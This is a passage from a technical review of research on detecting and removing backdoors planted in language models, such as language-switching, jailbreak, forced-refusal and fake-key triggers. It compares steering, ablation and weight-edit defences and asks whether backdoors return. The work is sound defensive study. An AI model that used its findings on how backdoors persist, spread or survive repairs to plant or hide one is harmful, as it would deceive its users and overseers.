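Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through layers 8 to 30. The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, converts it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

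Kulumba and colleagues then broke the chain by replacing the activation at the last position with a corrupted one, one layer at a time. This removed about 95% or more of the French signal, whichever layer they chose. Replacing the activation at layer 31 leaves detection and nearly all of the signal's path untouched, but by this measure it looks the same as replacing it at layer 5.

The 95% figure comes from corrupting the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". With random noise the effect exceeded 100%, which means the noise pushed the model further from French than removing the trigger should. In six of the ten cases examined, the noise also produced degenerate text such as repeated characters and HTML tags. A suppression score above 100% is therefore a warning sign of damage.

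### Adding the backdoor vector to clean inputs

If a direction carries the backdoor's signal, adding it to an input without the trigger should produce the attacker's output. This reverse test is useful because general damage can easily stop a model from writing a particular sentence but is very unlikely to make it write that sentence.

Yu and colleagues ran the test with the same backdoor vector they subtracted to suppress their backdoors. They added it to the activation at the last token of clean prompts, one layer at a time, and reported the highest ASR across layers.

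| Model and backdoor | Clean input | Plus the backdoor vector | Plus random-head vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, wrong label | 0% | 48.39% | 1.94% |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed output | 0% | 66.02% | 1.25% |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak | 0% | 85.16% | 6.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong label | 0% | 100% | 0.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed output | 0% | 48.05% | 3.59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak | 0% | 26.56% | 0.63% |

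Damage to the model cannot plausibly explain the fixed-output results. Llama produced the attacker's exact sentence on about two thirds of the clean prompts. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence because their scoring rule also counts gibberish as a successful attack.

However, a vector unrelated to the trigger would also pass if it merely promoted the attacker's words, because adding it would make the model write the sentence and subtracting it would make the sentence less likely. This objection is especially serious for the fixed output, a stock refusal, since Kim and colleagues made their models refuse far more often just by adding a general refusal direction. Yu and colleagues also chose their 32 heads by how much each one raised the probability of the attacker's output on clean prompts, so the reverse test partly repeats the criterion that produced the vector.

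There is direct evidence that a steering vector can force a response without acting through that response's usual cause. In a progress report on working out a backdoor's trigger from its output, Qin, Hua and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to name two moons. They trained steering vectors that made it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, but none of the ten strongest sparse-autoencoder directions in those vectors related to Mars. In a model with a simple planted backdoor that made it refuse anything related to fruit, the trained vectors did consist of fruit-related directions.

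The Mars result is inconclusive because the autoencoder's labels may have missed a real connection. Yu and colleagues' vector is also more likely to contain the trigger's signal, because they computed it from activations on triggered prompts instead of training it to force an output. Still, the reverse test alone can't distinguish a trigger signal from a push towards certain words.

A backdoor with two conditions allows a cleaner test. Kim and colleagues' fake-key backdoor, for example, needs both the trigger and a coding request. A researcher could add the backdoor vector to clean prompts, only some of which ask for code. If the vector represents the trigger's presence, the key should appear only in answers to the coding requests. If it directly promotes the key's characters, the key should appear in other answers too.

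Their refusal backdoor would allow a similar test. Its training data included triggered harmful requests paired with ordinary safe refusals, so the trigger should produce the attacker's fixed refusal only for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model give the fixed refusal to every request, including harmful ones, probably encodes that fixed response itself.

A researcher who has the model from before the attack can also add the vector to it. That model never learned the trigger, so a vector that only signals the trigger should have little effect. A vector that promotes the output should still work, as the code and sentiment vectors did in the course project on steering a sleeper agent.

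A vector that directly raises the scores of the attacker's words should still work when applied close to the end of the model. Yu and colleagues found that theirs had almost no effect after layer 27, whether they added or subtracted it. This counts against the simplest form of the objection on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, but provides little evidence about Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28. The weak effect in late layers may also be partly due to activations, which tend to grow longer there, so that a vector of fixed length disturbs them less. And a vector could still work by putting the model into a general state of refusal in the middle layers.

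Even a convincing reverse test shows only that the direction can start the backdoor. The trigger might normally work through another mechanism as well. In Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, restoring the output of layer 17's attention module recovered 22% of the French signal on average, but switching that module off did not reliably stop the trigger from working.

### Activations after the edit

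A researcher can also check whether the treated model's activations on triggered inputs have become similar to those on clean inputs. Kim and colleagues did this for their weight edit, NEEDLE, by plotting Gemma's activations with the backdoor direction on one axis and the refusal directions on the other.

Triggered and clean responses in the refusal model overlapped after the edit. In the insult model, triggered activations returned to the clean position along the backdoor direction.

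The edit itself guarantees part of this result. NEEDLE changes each layer's output matrices so that they write nothing along that layer's backdoor direction b. The component of the residual stream along b is then the same after the layer as before it:

b·h(after the layer) = b·h(before the layer) + 0 + 0,

where the zeros are the contributions of the attention module and the MLP. The trigger can no longer shift the activation along b at that layer, so the two groups have to move closer on that axis. The same would happen in a model that answered every triggered prompt with nonsense.

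The guarantee is only partial because NEEDLE estimates a separate direction for each layer, so components that earlier layers added along layer 30's direction can still be present at layer 30. The complete return of the triggered activations is therefore partly a real finding, though fairly weak.

The refusal axis is more informative for the insult backdoor, because Kim and colleagues fitted NEEDLE's correction to the refusal components without any triggered prompts in that case. The refusal component of triggered activations still fell towards the clean level, which suggests that the later layers were processing those prompts more normally. It stayed above the clean level, so the trigger still had some effect. For the refusal backdoor, they did use triggered prompts to fit the correction, with the refusal components from clean prompts as the target, so the overlap on that axis is partly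 a result of the fitting.

A stronger test would train a new classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the edited model's activations, along directions that the edit did not target. The classifier would probably succeed, at least in the early layers, because NEEDLE leaves layers 1 to 11 unchanged. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that Gaperon models form a representation of the trigger within the first 7.5 to 25% of their layers. If the backdoors in Gemma work similarly, the model detects the trigger before the first edited layer, which is a third of the way through. NEEDLE would then disrupt the signal that follows detection, or the output, but not detection itself.

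If an edited model still recognises a trigger word but answers normally, the edit has met its goal, at least for that word. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable behaviours in models that use software tools.

Kim and colleagues also edited all 34 layers of the Gemma insult model. The ASR fell to 0%, compared with 3% for the standard edit, but the rate of accidental matches on clean prompts also fell, from 3% to 1%. The lower ASR is therefore not good evidence that the wider edit removed more of the backdoor. The wider edit also raised the capability loss from 0.21% to 4.05%.

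### What the removed direction encodes

To find out what the backdoor directions represent, Kim and colleagues translated them into words with the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer on average, and lists the words whose scores would rise most. They did the same with a random direction in each model. The table gives the top four words for each direction.

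| Direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult backdoor | stupid, idiots, Bad, ignorant | stupid, bad, idiot, dumb |
| Refusal backdoor | bad, horrible, terrible, Sorry | assistant, sorry, assistance, apologize |
| Fake-key backdoor | Bad, KEY, BAT, MAGIC | KEY, Bad, TOKEN, SECRET |
| Random | ratios, arantee, means, Fruit | newInstance, deal, Dao, overlapping |

The backdoor directions clearly relate to the attacks, which makes it less likely that NEEDLE works by removing something generic. But the lists don't show whether a direction carries the trigger's signal or only information about the output. For the insult backdoor, the direction comes from comparing responses that say "You are stupid!" with ordinary answers, so insults should top the list even if the direction contains no trigger signal.

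The refusal backdoor is a better test because the researchers used the same response text with and without the trigger. On Qwen, the direction still decodes into apologies, so the trigger must have changed what the model was preparing to write. On Gemma, three of the four decoded words are negative adjectives, which may come from the "Bad" in the trigger "BadMagic". The fake-key directions contain pieces of both the trigger and the key, so they may mix the signal with the output.

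Another experiment hints that on Gemma the insult direction acts mainly while the model is writing its response. When Kim and colleagues estimated the direction at the last token of the prompt, removing it left the ASR at 100%. When they estimated it over the whole response, removing it in the same way lowered the ASR to 5.5%. On Qwen, removing the direction estimated at the last prompt token left an ASR of 9%, so the backdoor may work differently in the two models.

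### Altered triggers and other backdoors

A repair that blocks only the exact trigger can look complete if no variants are tested. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French backdoor still works when the trigger's words are reordered. The original phrase worked 98.9% of the time, four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed phrase worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens across the words nearly disabled the backdoor, with the model preferring French in 12% of cases, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

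A researcher can test the intervention by trying altered triggers on the untreated model, keeping those that work, and running them on the treated model. They should all fail if the intervention blocked a signal they share, but some should still work if it only stopped the model from detecting the original string. Kim and colleagues used the same trigger to estimate each direction and to test the edit, so their ASRs don't show whether the edit would also stop altered versions of the trigger.

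Backdoors with entirely different triggers can share later stages too. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors of their own in models that already had an unknown one, then trained the models to answer normally when the new triggers appeared. Across three models, the ASR of the unknown backdoors fell to 4.41% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left averages of 41 to 90% on those models, so further training alone does not explain the drop.

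In a case study of one model, activations for the different triggers followed separate paths through the middle layers but ended up close together in the final layer. Lin and colleagues think the new backdoors overwrite the old one's output, so that removing the new backdoors also removes the old one. Their method retrains the model, so their result doesn't show that ablating a single direction would generalise as well.

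*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports similar but incomplete spillover. Across models with up to four backdoors each, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. The other eight remained, so a researcher can't assume that a repair covers untested triggers.

Bouger and colleagues' design is good for testing what determines the spillover. They planted eight backdoors in four pairs, such as two that switch the language and two that force a fixed sentence, then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the others. If two backdoors share an output stage, removing one should weaken its partner more than it weakens the other six. Antoun and colleagues' results suggest that the answer could depend on model size. The French and German triggers partly share sparse-autoencoder features in their 8-billion-parameter model but not in their 1-billion-parameter one.

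### Whether the backdoor returns

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns as soon as someone runs the model without steering. Permanent edits and retraining are harder to judge, because traces in the weights could make the behaviour easy to restore. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low ASR does not mean a defence has eliminated the backdoor's features. This matters in practice because people often fine-tune a repaired model for their own purposes, which could restore the backdoor.

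*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares defences by how quickly the backdoor returns when a vision-language model is poisoned again. The backdoor returned quickly after pruning-based defences and much more slowly after one that removes directions from the weights. The paper concludes that pruning had suppressed the behaviour but left its underlying structure in place.

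The backdoor may also return slowly because the defence damaged the model and made it slower to learn anything. To check, the researcher could teach each treated model a harmless new behaviour and compare the learning speeds. The researcher could also train the backdoor into a model that never had it. If the treated model learns the backdoor no faster than this one, little of the old mechanism probably remains.

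Nobody seems to have run such a test on NEEDLE. Kim and colleagues list later fine-tuning and renewed poisoning as work still to do.

### When normal functions share the machinery

Removing a backdoor without affecting the model's other behavior may not be possible if the backdoor depends on parts of the model that are also used for ordinary tasks. Two studies of the French-switching backdoor, by overlapping research teams, seem at first to reach conflicting conclusions about this.

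Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter most to the trigger and those that matter most to ordinary language choice. For the trigger, they compared the real phrase with fake Latin phrases of the same length. For ordinary language, they compared contexts written in the target language with English ones. They took the top ten heads from each comparison and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either:

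J = shared / (20 − shared).

For French and German across three model sizes, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were shared. Two random sets of ten would have an expected J below 0.01. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers. The heads therefore seem to be a normal part of how the model chooses a language, and the backdoor uses them.

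Kulumba and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to tell French from English activations. These classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet disrupting the trigger's position at any of those layers stopped the model from switching to French. They concluded that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction.

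The evidence for this geometry is fairly weak. Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm it by measuring the natural French direction, but that direction was well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger was best hidden, there was no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. They did establish that classifiers trained on ordinary French fail to detect the signal in those layers.

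The two findings, one about which heads are involved and the other about which directions carry the information, are compatible because a single head can write different information in different directions. Both studies also find sharing near the output, where Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP processes both the trigger's signal and ordinary French.

It could therefore matter a lot where a researcher intervenes. Ablating the trigger's own direction in the middle layers might stop the switch without harming ordinary French, while disabling the last MLP's response would probably harm both. Kulumba and colleagues did not test the first option. They replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation at one position, which sometimes led to nonsense. This intervention was too crude to show whether the trigger's direction can be removed separately.

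Switching off attention heads that a backdoor shares with ordinary language processing does not always harm normal performance. Lasnier and colleagues compared switching off the shared heads with switching off random ones. For German, switching off the shared heads made the model worse at predicting both triggered and ordinary text. For French, it had no significant effect on either kind of text in the two larger models, perhaps because extensive training on French gave them other routes to the same output. Switching off those heads would therefore not have been an effective defence against the French trigger in these models.

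If the backdoor and a normal function depend on the same parts of the model, even a targeted removal may damage that function. Suppose that removing a German-switching backdoor makes the model's ordinary German worse but leaves its English and arithmetic unchanged, while control interventions of equal size do not selectively harm its German. This pattern suggests that the backdoor and ordinary German share components, since a blunt intervention would be more likely to damage all three abilities. The evidence is stronger if the researcher measured the overlap beforehand and predicted which function would suffer. The loss still matters to anyone who needs the model to write German.

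The same conflict arises with NEEDLE, but NEEDLE gives priority to the normal function, refusal. The cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the protected directions was below 0.2 for the fake-key backdoors, which the edit suppressed completely. The similarity was 0.86 for Qwen's refusal backdoor, where the edit did worst, so only about half of the backdoor direction's length lay outside the protected space (√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51).
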